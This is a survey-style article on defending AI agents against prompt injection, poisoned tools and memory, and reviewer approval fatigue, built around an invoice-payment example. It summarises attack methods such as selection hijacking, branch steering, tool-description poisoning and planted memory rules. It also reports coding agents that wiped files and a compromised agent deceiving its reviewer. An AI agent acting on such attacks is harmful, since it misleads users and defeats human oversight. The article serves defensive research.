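A value can be false even when the check identifies its source exactly and the policy is right to accept that source. In the invoice example, the policy accepts any amount up to 5,000 dollars from the email. If the supplier is owed 4,200 dollars and the email lists 4,900, the payment passes the check.

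*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that use websites. Its system hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page before the agent sees the page. As in FIDES, the agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the model may give only restricted answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. In tests with strengthened attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, no planted instruction took control of the agent.

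An attacker can still cause a wrong answer in the right format. For example, a user might ask the agent to find the critical bug report in a software project and act on it. An attacker who writes one of the reports can make the quarantined model select that report as the critical one, so the agent performs the requested action on the wrong item. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking.

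One suggested defense is to ask about all the candidates in parallel and treat more than one match as a sign of tampering. This should help if the real report also matches, but not if the attacker's is the only match. When the agent needs an overall view of many reviews, the system asks about each one separately. A malicious review can then distort only its own rating, so the attacker would have to control a large share of the reviews.

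False information can also change which part of an approved plan runs, as when a false shipping confirmation triggers a payment too early. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same problem in a multi-agent system, where untrusted data can affect which planned branch runs but can't add a new one.

Better tracking could help with branch steering by recording that the email determined which branch the agent took. A policy could then hold the payment for a person to review. This is harder for an agent that operates a computer by clicking, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so a rule about clicks alone is of little use.

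Some harms come entirely from the wording of a message. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five general rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as misinformation, bad advice or privacy leaks, which can't be detected from the sequence of calls. About 29% of the STAC cases also depended on content.

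A record of a message's origins can't establish that the message is safe to act on, since a harmful message may come from exactly the sources the user intended. Catching it requires judging the message itself or comparing its claims with independent information. If a supplier sends an invoice, for example, the company could check the amount against its purchase order, provided the supplier can't edit the order too.

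### Trusted sources that somebody has compromised

An agent relies on descriptions of its tools as well as on the user's request and the company directory. These descriptions often come from outside companies. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that an MCP server supplies its own list of tools, and the agent's software typically shows all of them to the model. Approving a server therefore means approving every tool it offers, including any it adds later.

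An attacker who changes a tool's description can influence which tool the agent chooses and what arguments it writes. ARM therefore gives tool descriptions its lowest trust level, below web pages. It also blocks a tool if its input format has changed since the first call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends signing tool definitions and storing a hash of each approved version so that the software can detect later changes.

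Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious wording is less reliable. In tests in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), it rejected fewer than half of the attack scenarios. The paper also recommends that a person approve new or changed descriptions.

A signature shows who published a tool, but not whether the tool is safe. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, wrote signed tools that did their advertised jobs while hidden code tried to leak private data. They ran 153 attacks against each of several defences:

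| Defence | Attack runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature only | 114 |
| Signature and labels on each reply | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| The same, restarting the tool for every call | 15 |
| Germline execution | 0 |

The labels helped little because they are assigned as if a tool's reply depended only on the current call. A malicious tool can keep a salary sheet from one call and add it to a later request that should contain only an invoice. Aun and colleagues also showed this problem in CaMeL. One tool repeated a private email in its second reply, CaMeL labelled the reply public, and its policy allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. The attack worked only if the company had declared that the tool had no side effects, a declaration CaMeL does not verify.

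Aun and colleagues propose a defence called germline execution, which runs each call in temporary copies of the tool. Each copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to see, and the software discards the copy afterwards. Hidden code still runs, but it has no forbidden data to send. Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, so their test result doesn't show how the system would perform against other people's attacks. They also prove a guarantee under stated assumptions.

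The guarantee covers only leaks. Suppose the company's payment tool contains hidden code. The agent correctly proposes paying 2046 and the check approves the call, but the tool sends the bank an instruction to pay 7731. The guarantee still holds, because the bank is a permitted destination and no secret has leaked. A check that runs before the call can't detect this, but the company could compare the bank's confirmation with the approved payment.

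### Planted text in memory and files

An agent's own notes can also become a compromised source. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that get an agent to save untrusted text in its memory or working files. The agent later reads that text as if it were one of its own rules. Saving the text may look like an ordinary edit, and the harm may come many steps later.

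The ClawTrojan benchmark contains 339 attacks of this kind. An undefended agent running on GPT-5.4 carried out 95.5% of the harmful steps. In a preliminary test, none of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the same model, so resistance to a single planted instruction is weak evidence that an agent will resist text it has already saved.

Tan and colleagues built DASGuard, a defence that examines a change before the agent saves it. It looks for text that would act as an instruction, traces where the text came from, and removes it or blocks the change unless the user authorised it. DASGuard reduced the attack success rate to 15.8%, compared with 74.3% for an adapted version of CaMeL. Without DASGuard's source labels, the rate rose to 92.7%, so most of the protection depended on provenance.

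These results come from a simulated workspace, and Tan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to DASGuard. The defence also had a false positive rate of 13.0% on 92 harmless or borderline steps. It labels an existing file as clean unless the text matches something it flagged earlier, so if it misses a planted rule the first time, it may treat the saved copy as clean.

An insider in finance who changes the supplier's account in the directory is harder to catch, because the source is labeled correctly. Masking untrusted parts of web pages has a similar limit, and Nikolić and colleagues explicitly assume that the site's owner is honest.

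Kekatos and colleagues propose trusting only contacts that existed before the current session, and asking for confirmation of every new payee. They could not test either rule because the recorded runs lack the information needed. If the record included the date of the directory change, these rules might catch a recent edit, but an insider could evade them by making the change months in advance. A company could instead require a second employee to confirm new bank details with the supplier before they enter the directory.

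### Mistakes without an attacker

The agent can also choose the wrong action even when every source is trustworthy. Suppose the directory lists two suppliers with similar names, and the user asks the agent to pay one of them a stated amount. If the agent selects the other supplier's account, the payment still passes the check, because the account comes from the directory and the amount comes from the user.

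Some evidence suggests that errors like this are common. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 attack-free AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both allowed 22 plans that did not do what the user had asked. The checks worked correctly, since the plans broke no rule about origins. Chinaei similarly describes ARM's trust level as a worst-case estimate based on sources, not a judgement of whether the content is good.

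A more detailed record wouldn't stop the payment to the wrong supplier, though it might help somebody find the mistake later. To stop the payment, the system has to compare the proposed action with what the user wanted, as ProvenanceGuard tries to do, or ask the user. A company should therefore keep its ordinary payment limits and duplicate-invoice checks, even for calls whose inputs all come from trusted sources.

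## How many harmless actions are held, and how is that number cut?

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 consequential calls in a month, and one of them is an attack. The company's check catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls. These numbers are invented, but 2% isn't pessimistic, given that AGATE interrupted more than half of the harmless file-processing scenarios that Zhang and colleagues tried. The month's holds are:

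```
harmless calls held:   9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200
attacks held:              1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
share that are attacks:  0.99 / 200.97 ≈ 0.5%
```

A reviewer who opens one of these holds has about a one in 200 chance of finding an attack, although the check is right about 98% of harmless calls and 99% of attacks. The general formula is:

```
P(attack | hold) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

Here p is the share of calls that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the check catches, and f is the share of harmless calls it flags. When attacks are this rare, the reviewer's workload depends almost entirely on f. Raising d from 99% to 100% would still leave about 200 holds a month, while halving f would cut them to about 100. f would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the holds to be real attacks.

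### Holding everything tainted

A company could instead hold every consequential call an agent makes after reading untrusted text. Suppose this rule covers 6,000 of the 10,000 calls, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each.

| Rule | Holds per month | Share that are attacks | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the calls the check flags | About 200 | 1 in 200 | 7 hours |
| Hold every call from a tainted context | 6,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 200 hours |
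| Hold every consequential call | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 333 hours |

If the labels are right, the second rule catches every attack that comes through untrusted text. Compared with the first rule, it stops one more attack every 100 months and holds about 580,000 more actions in that time.

The 99% detection rate makes that trade look very poor, but an attacker who searches for wording that gets past the check can push the rate far lower, as happened with MELON. Rewording doesn't get an attack past a rule based on labels, so the useful question is how many of the 6,000 holds a company can avoid while keeping that rule.

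Many harmless holds are also repeats. If an agent reads a supplier's invoice each month and then pays the account listed in the directory, a check that applies a single label to the whole context will hold every payment. Changing how the agent handles this one task would remove all of those holds.

### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much a check relies on people. Both start from v(τ), the number of tool calls in a run τ that fail the policy and therefore need a person.

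```
HITL load = sum of v(τᵢ) over the tasks completed successfully

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / (all tasks)
```

HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anybody, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes if it may ask as often as it likes. In this invented example, an agent attempts five tasks:

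| Task | Completed? | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the rent | Yes | 0 |
| Forward the invoice to a colleague | Yes | 0 |
| Pay the invoice | Yes | 1 |
| Work through a list of jobs in an email | Yes | 4 |
| Book a trip | No | 6 |

The HITL load is 5, because the six interventions on the failed trip don't count. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, and TCR@4 and TCR@∞ are both 80%.

These measures affect how to interpret earlier results. When Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, FIDES couldn't ask a person for approval, so its score was a TCR@0. The ordinary agent could take any action, which amounts to TCR@∞ with a person who approves everything. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the better comparison is with an agent that asks before every consequential call, since many products work this way. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read files without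 asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

The right comparison depends on what the company would do without labels. Labels save staff work if they would otherwise have to approve every payment. But if the company would otherwise let agents pay without supervision, labels add holds, and the drop in unassisted completion is a real drawback.

### Planning around the policy

An agent running on FIDES has no information about which calls the policy will stop. It may open an email it doesn't need to read, and every later payment will need approval. Prudentia, a planner Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, uses the same labels and checks but gives the model information about them. It makes three changes.

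Each tool's description includes its policy, and the model tracks whether its own context is still trusted. The model can therefore predict that `pay` will run without approval now but will need approval once it has read the invoice email.

Second, Prudentia delays reading untrusted text. Before the model opens a variable, it must call a planning tool and write down why it needs the contents, why the quarantined model can't do the job, and which consequential calls will follow. Prudentia also instructs the model to first make the calls that need a trusted context. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the rent and then summarise the supplier's emails, it can do both without a person's approval as long as it pays the rent first. The payment would need approval if the agent had already read the emails.

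Third, when the model opens a document, it can ask the user to endorse it. Endorsement declares the document trusted, so the context stays trusted and later calls run without further questions, whereas approving a held call lets only that call run. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. Without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, they answer only one question.

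Asking the user to endorse a text wastes their time if the agent will make no consequential calls after reading it. The model is therefore instructed to ask for endorsement only when it expects to make more than one such call. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted descriptions of three appointments and a link from an email. The agent planned its calls, found that none needed a trusted context, and opened the text without asking the user.

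Once the agent has opened one variable without endorsement, Prudentia opens all the others, because the context is already tainted and hiding them would no longer reduce the number of approvals.

Prudentia doesn't let a user declare a private document public in advance, because whether sharing it is acceptable depends on the recipient. Kolluri and colleagues instead require approval for individual calls.

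### How much Prudentia saves

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo without attacks, running each test five times and averaging the results. The first agent asks before every consequential call. The second has one label for its context and asks only when a call fails the policy. The third is FIDES, with the same option to ask, and the fourth is Prudentia. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

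| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of questions | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% |
| One label | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% |
| FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% |

The first two agents complete the same share of tasks because the label affects only which calls go to a person, and in the test every call sent to a person counts as approved. Even this crude label removes a third of the questions. Prudentia's load is 2.9 times lower than the load of the agent that asks every time. Most of this reduction comes from FIDES, and Prudentia's own planning lowers the load only from 18.8 to 16.4.

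The results for the other models are more mixed. Each cell below shows the HITL load, followed by the share of tasks completed with unlimited questions.

| Model | Asks every time | One label | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 39.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 40.4 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

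Prudentia does best with GPT-5, completing 72.7% of tasks without asking anyone. The ordinary agent completed about as many with a person approving every consequential call. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, a load of 7.3 is about one question for every 11 completed tasks. The agent that asks every time needed about three questions for every four completed tasks.

With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia asked three times as many questions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). GPT-4o had also struggled with hidden variables in the FIDES tests by Costa and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues state that Prudentia "consistently reduces HITL load compared to all baselines", but it did not do so with GPT-4o in their tests.

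FIDES without the new planner also has less of an advantage on newer models than on o3-mini. With o4-mini and GPT-5, it asked roughly as many questions as the agent with one label, although it completed more tasks. This is probably because these models open hidden variables unnecessarily, which Prudentia tries to correct.

With o3-mini, allowing the first agent a single question raises its completion rate from 24.3% (TCR@0) to 54.4% (TCR@1), and unlimited further questions add only eight percentage points. Most AgentDojo tasks therefore contain at most one consequential call. Endorsement avoids the most questions on long lists of jobs, so a company whose agents work through such lists might see a larger reduction than AgentDojo shows, provided its staff are willing to endorse whole documents.

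Kolluri and colleagues also tested the agents on WASP, a benchmark for web agents with 84 cases on copies of GitLab and Reddit. In each case, the user asks for a comment or an upvote, and the agent encounters text planted to divert it. The ordinary agent has to ask about every click and keystroke, and it averaged between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia needed none with any of the four models tested.

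Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting. With o3-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, because the planted text could no longer interfere with the planner.

An agent can upvote a post without reading it, which makes a load of zero less remarkable. Kolluri and colleagues say FIDES gets similar results on WASP. The problem would be harder if the user wanted the agent to reply to what a post says.

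### Endorsing a poisoned document

Suppose a colleague forwards an email listing ten payments, and somebody has changed one of the account numbers to 7731. If each payment needs approval, the reviewer checks that number separately, and one careless approval loses one payment. If the agent instead asks for endorsement of the list, the reviewer sees it once, and all ten payments run even if they miss the false number. The list might also contain an instruction to change the supplier's directory entry, which the agent would then trust and could follow without asking.

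*PerMIT* (2026) describes a security design for agents with long-term memory and examines what happens after a user carelessly endorses one poisoned summary. The agent can then read the summary, which can mislead its later reasoning and direct it to send data out through tools that no longer require permission.

The design limits the damage by still blocking text from a sensitive tool unless the user typed it or endorsed it for that tool, and by logging the endorsement so that somebody can trace the harm afterwards. An optional stricter setting adds another question before endorsed text goes to a data tool outside the endorsement's scope.

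*PerMIT* also points out a gap in approving values one at a time. A user might approve a recipient for the email tool and separately approve a message body, without agreeing to send that message to that person. In the invoice example, separately approving account 2046 and the amount of 4,200 dollars doesn't mean the user agreed to pay that amount to that account.

Endorsement is safer when it covers less text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which sets out a small programming language for agents, gives the example of an agent that reads an email and copies its category into the subject of a reply. The program first maps the model's answer to one of a fixed set of categories and then endorses the result, without a person having to look at the email. With n categories, an attacker controls at most log₂ n bits, so eight categories give the attacker at most three bits, which is too few to write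 a sentence.

Branch steering is still possible, and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that a single bit can be enough for it. Restricting the answer works best when every permitted value is harmless, as with a label on a reply.

### Verifying a value without asking anyone

Seip and colleagues try to avoid using a reviewer at all. Their system, SA-CUA, is for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. It masks the untrusted parts of the screen before the planner sees them. When the planner needs a value from a masked area, SA-CUA endorses the value only if an independent source confirms it.

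In one example, the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names `termcolor`. The obvious method is to ask a second language model whether that is the right package. But an attacker could choose a package name that itself contains an argument for installing it, and the second model would read the name. SA-CUA avoids this by never showing the candidate to whatever decides the right answer:

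1. A component that hasn't seen the forum post works out what the value should be, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, a contact book or the planner's own knowledge.
2. Ordinary code compares the value from the post with this expectation.
3. If they match, the value becomes trusted. Otherwise the planner can't use it in a consequential action.

Security researchers call this robust endorsement. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a value they chose through it. For the ten payments, the software could compare each account with the directory and endorse the nine that match, without asking anyone to read the list.

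Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value with a false one of the same type, such as an email address that closely resembles a colleague's. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of tasks against an undefended agent and on none against SA-CUA. SA-CUA completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for the undefended agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA completed 69.2%, more than the undefended agent's 60.3%, because an agent that adopts a false value usually fails the user's task.

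On ordinary tasks without attacks, the loss was much larger. Completion fell from 58.3% to between 30.6% and 38.9% on 36 desktop tasks, and from just over 90% to about 50% on 99 web tasks. Some of these tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm. For example, if a user asks the agent to buy a laptop in a certain condition, the seller's description is often the only evidence of its condition.

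SA-CUA therefore reduces interruptions partly by failing tasks that it could have completed if a person had answered one question. It also uses a classifier to return vague requests to the user before the agent begins, which is a better time to ask because the user is still at the keyboard and no attacker has had a chance to influence the question. For a company that wants its suppliers paid, a sensible compromise would be to verify values automatically where possible and hold only the actions whose values can't be verified that way.

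Independent sources can be wrong too. In the tests, SA-CUA treats the code-hosting site GitHub as an authority on which software is genuine, although anyone can publish there. Seip and colleagues accept this because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

### What the load leaves out

The HITL load counts interventions only on harmless tasks that the agent completed. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed runs on the grounds that a user would probably stop them early. They also observed that agents in failed runs often kept retrying actions that the policy had stopped. A real user would receive some of the resulting questions before giving up. With GPT-5, Prudentia failed about 19 of the 97 tasks. If each failure produced two questions, that would add 38 to a load of 7.3.

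The measure also assumes that reviewers approve every harmless call and stop every harmful one, so Kolluri and colleagues can treat all four agents as equally secure and compare only how often they ask. If reviewers make mistakes, an agent that asks less often may also be safer, because reviewers give each question more attention. Costa and colleagues add that attackers can exploit confirmation prompts by deceiving the person who answers them.

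A company may also hold payments for reasons unrelated to prompt injection. Labels don't detect when an agent has misread the request, and some rules require a person's signature wherever the data came from. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. A firm that requires a signature on every payment above 4,000 dollars will still have somebody look at this invoice.

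Another way to cut the number of holds is to hold only calls above a set severity. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates a check with two severity thresholds. A person reviews any call above the higher threshold and any tainted call above the lower one. Reviewing tainted calls cut the success rate of one class of simulated attacker from 23.1% to 8.7% and required 0.57 reviews per harmless task.

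Raising only the first threshold then cut reviews from 0.56 to 0.38 per task, with almost no change in harm. Raising the second threshold too far removed the benefit entirely, because reviewers no longer saw tainted calls of moderate severity. For the invoice agent, raising only the first threshold would mean letting larger payments through when all their inputs are trusted, while still reviewing quite small ones that take an account number from an email. The advice is plausible, but the simulation relies on assumptions about how reviewers behave and how often taint tracking fails, so a company can't use its numbers to set its own thresholds.

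The same simulation includes attackers who send reviewers many requests to wear them down, which increases the harm. HITL load covers only harmless tasks, so it leaves out the extra work from these requests.

### Ranking alerts by their history

Security teams faced too many alerts long before AI agents. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by the security company FireEye, which found that most organisations received 17,000 alerts a week from software that looks for intruders. More than half were false, and staff properly investigated only 4%. When attackers stole 40 million card records from the retailer Target in 2013, the alerts fired, but the security team had seen many like them and took them for false alarms.

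NoDoze uses provenance to decide which alerts people should read first. In its main example, ransomware that a receptionist downloaded from a website and a diagnostic script that technical support ran each make an unusual connection from an office computer to another machine. The two connections look alike, so NoDoze traces what led to each one and what followed it. The ransomware leaves a trail of events that the company has rarely or never seen, while the support script runs commands that staff use all the time.

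For each event, NoDoze calculates how often the same source has done the same thing to the same target:

```
M(event) = times this exact event happened
           / times this source did this kind of thing to any target
```

It then multiplies these values along the chain of events and subtracts the result from one:

```
anomaly = 1 − product over the chain of (IN × M × OUT × α)
```

IN and OUT are weights that depend on how the programs and files at either end normally behave. The factor α corrects for length, since a longer chain would otherwise look more suspicious just because it multiplies more numbers below one.

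With the other factors set to one, a chain of three common events with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets an anomaly score of 0.35. If the last event is rare, with a value of 0.01, the score rises to 0.99, which is enough to move the alert towards the top of the list.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze for five days on 191 computers at NEC Labs America. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from attacks the researchers had staged and 314 were false. With the cut-off set low enough to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. At an assumed 20 minutes per alert, this would save analysts about 90 hours.

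A company should expect a worse result than this test produced, for two reasons. Hassan and colleagues chose the cut-off that kept every attack in this set, and a new attack might score below it. They also staged 50 attacks in a week, so about half of the remaining alerts were real. If only one attack had occurred, the analysts would still have had about 50 false alarms to read.

NoDoze can't find an attack that the original detector missed, and the NoDoze paper excludes attackers who deliberately imitate normal activity. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) criticises this kind of ranking because many attackers now use the system's ordinary commands, which look as common as legitimate work. *Carbon Filter* (2024) adds that tracing an alert's history takes a lot of computation and requires a complete record of events.

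A company could rank its agents' held payments in the same way, so that a reviewer with 200 holds reads the strangest first. A payment to 7731 would come near the top if the company had never paid that account and had never taken an account number from an email. But the first payment to an honest new supplier would rank just as high. The dishonest supplier's second payment might rank near the bottom, because the company pays that account every month.

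## Do reviewers catch the dangerous action among the harmless ones?

A hold stops a bad payment only if the reviewer rejects the payment. When Kolluri and colleagues compared agents by HITL load, they assumed that reviewers always reject bad payments. Four studies of how people supervise agents suggest that reviewers often approve actions they should refuse, and that some no longer read the requests.

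### Requests that nobody reads

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. A coding agent writes and runs software, often on the user's own computer. Of the reports, 205 are GitHub issues. In 158 cases somebody suffered confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage.

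User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not show what the action would do. Six reports are in both groups.

For example, an agent may ask to run `python3 setup.py`. Approval lets the script run whatever code it contains, even though the request looks like routine installation. In another case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed the user a long line of shell code to change one word in a file. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files.

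We can't tell from these numbers how often reviewers fail, because nobody files a report when a reviewer refuses a dangerous command. The numbers do show that asking for approval less often would solve only part of the problem. Fewer requests might persuade users to leave approval switched on, but someone who sees only `python3 setup.py` still has to guess whether it is safe to run.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

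A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, saw many similar requests, and "stopped caring". Another reads nothing when a delivery is due in three hours. The decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests is called approval fatigue.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one hold in 200 is an attack, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. Reviewers need to catch the attacks, and the 93% figure doesn't show whether their few rejections include them.

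In the survey, about 77% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% with requests they did not expect. Two thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. These sensible habits give little protection against a false account number, because the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, so a payment to 7731 is expected and fits the task.

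All of these answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of the reviewers have become less careful. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of preference. If the payment software stopped requesting approval after a reviewer had approved 30 payments, it might be relying on approvals the reviewer gave out of fatigue.

### Asking every time, or setting rules in advance

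Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observed what people approve instead of asking them. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

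The study compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people answered only when a language model referred an action to them. The model referred ten actions, including all seven that were overreach.
- 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

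| | Every action | Model refers actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between people with rules and the group with the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

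The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without stopping any useful work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

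People also went against their earlier answers. Before the simulation, Yan had asked them about some of the same actions. In the group with rules, 17 of the 35 later approved at least one action they had said the agent should never take.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, so the figures overstate how often people made mistakes. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have found the call useful. The same could be true of a $12 travel insurance policy. But 35% also let the agent read private messages that had nothing to do with the tasks, which is harder to explain as a preference. Participants risked no real money or data, so they may have been less careful than usual.

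Asking people fewer questions did not make them more careful in this test. The group with the model answered about half as many questions as the group that judged everything, yet it approved slightly more overreach. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers think harder when software asks them less often. Eighteen questions in one short session are unlikely to tire anyone, so we can infer little from the result about a reviewer who opens 200 holds every month.

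People who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, a reviewer could clear 200 holds in under half an hour, while two-minute reviews would take seven hours. But eight seconds is too short to open the invoice and look up the supplier, let alone telephone anyone.

### Four versions of the same request

The information on the screen may matter as much as the number of requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using attacks that are hard to see in a single action. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent fill `report.csv` with the complete invoice data, and the agent then requests approval to send the file to the auditor.

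The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file's contents with the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 people each of four approval screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which produced 960 decisions. The screens were:

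1. A short description of the action.
2. The description and the exact arguments of the call.
3. The arguments, the user's original instructions, and a log of the agent's earlier actions in time order.
4. The same facts as the third screen, arranged around the consequence. A statement above the buttons explained what the file contained and where it would go, with links to the log entries that supported this.

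| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People shown a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. Giving them more facts produced most of the improvement. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points in harmful approvals, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

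The statement didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the plain log and seven of 30 with the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files, each made from the last.

Fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose a company has 200 holds on harmless payments in a month and one on an attack. Applying the rates from the experiment gives:

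| Screen | Chance of stopping the attack | Harmless payments refused | Reading time for 200 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 17 | 54 minutes |
| Consequence | 76% | 28 | 111 minutes |

An extra hour of reading and 11 more refused payments seem worthwhile if a successful attack costs 4,200 dollars or more. But a real company should expect to catch a smaller share of attacks than the volunteers did. The volunteers knew little about how often attacks occurred, and half the requests they saw were attacks. A reviewer who has opened 150 harmless holds in a row will probably look less closely at the next. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend that later studies vary the share of harmful requests.

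### A hold notice for the invoice

In these results, reviewers did better when they saw the exact arguments, and better still when they also saw the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted some of the same information. Nearly half wanted to see which resources the agent had accessed. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, so the researchers recommend showing this in permission prompts.

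Suppose the agent proposes to pay the account ending in 7731. A notice based on these findings might look like this:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Pay this month's invoice from the supplier." |
| Action on hold | Pay 4,200 dollars to the account ending in 7731. |
| Origin | The account number and the amount come from an email sent from outside the company. (Link to the email.) |
| Destination | The supplier directory lists a different account, ending in 2046. The company has never paid 7731. (Link to the directory entry.) |
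| Consequence | Approval will send 4,200 dollars to an account that nobody at the company has confirmed. The bank may be unable to recover it. |
| Not known | Whether the supplier has changed banks. |
| Choices | Keep the payment on hold and call the supplier on a number already on file; reject this payment; reject it and stop the agent from paying this invoice another way; approve this payment once. |

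The software should fill in the notice from the recorded call and its sources. If the agent wrote the notice, a planted instruction could make it describe the payment as routine. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studies how easily a compromised agent can deceive its user, and according to Hossain and colleagues' summary, it found that people rarely notice. For the same reason, the notice should not repeat the email's explanation that the bank details have changed. The reviewer can follow the link and read that explanation in the stranger's email.

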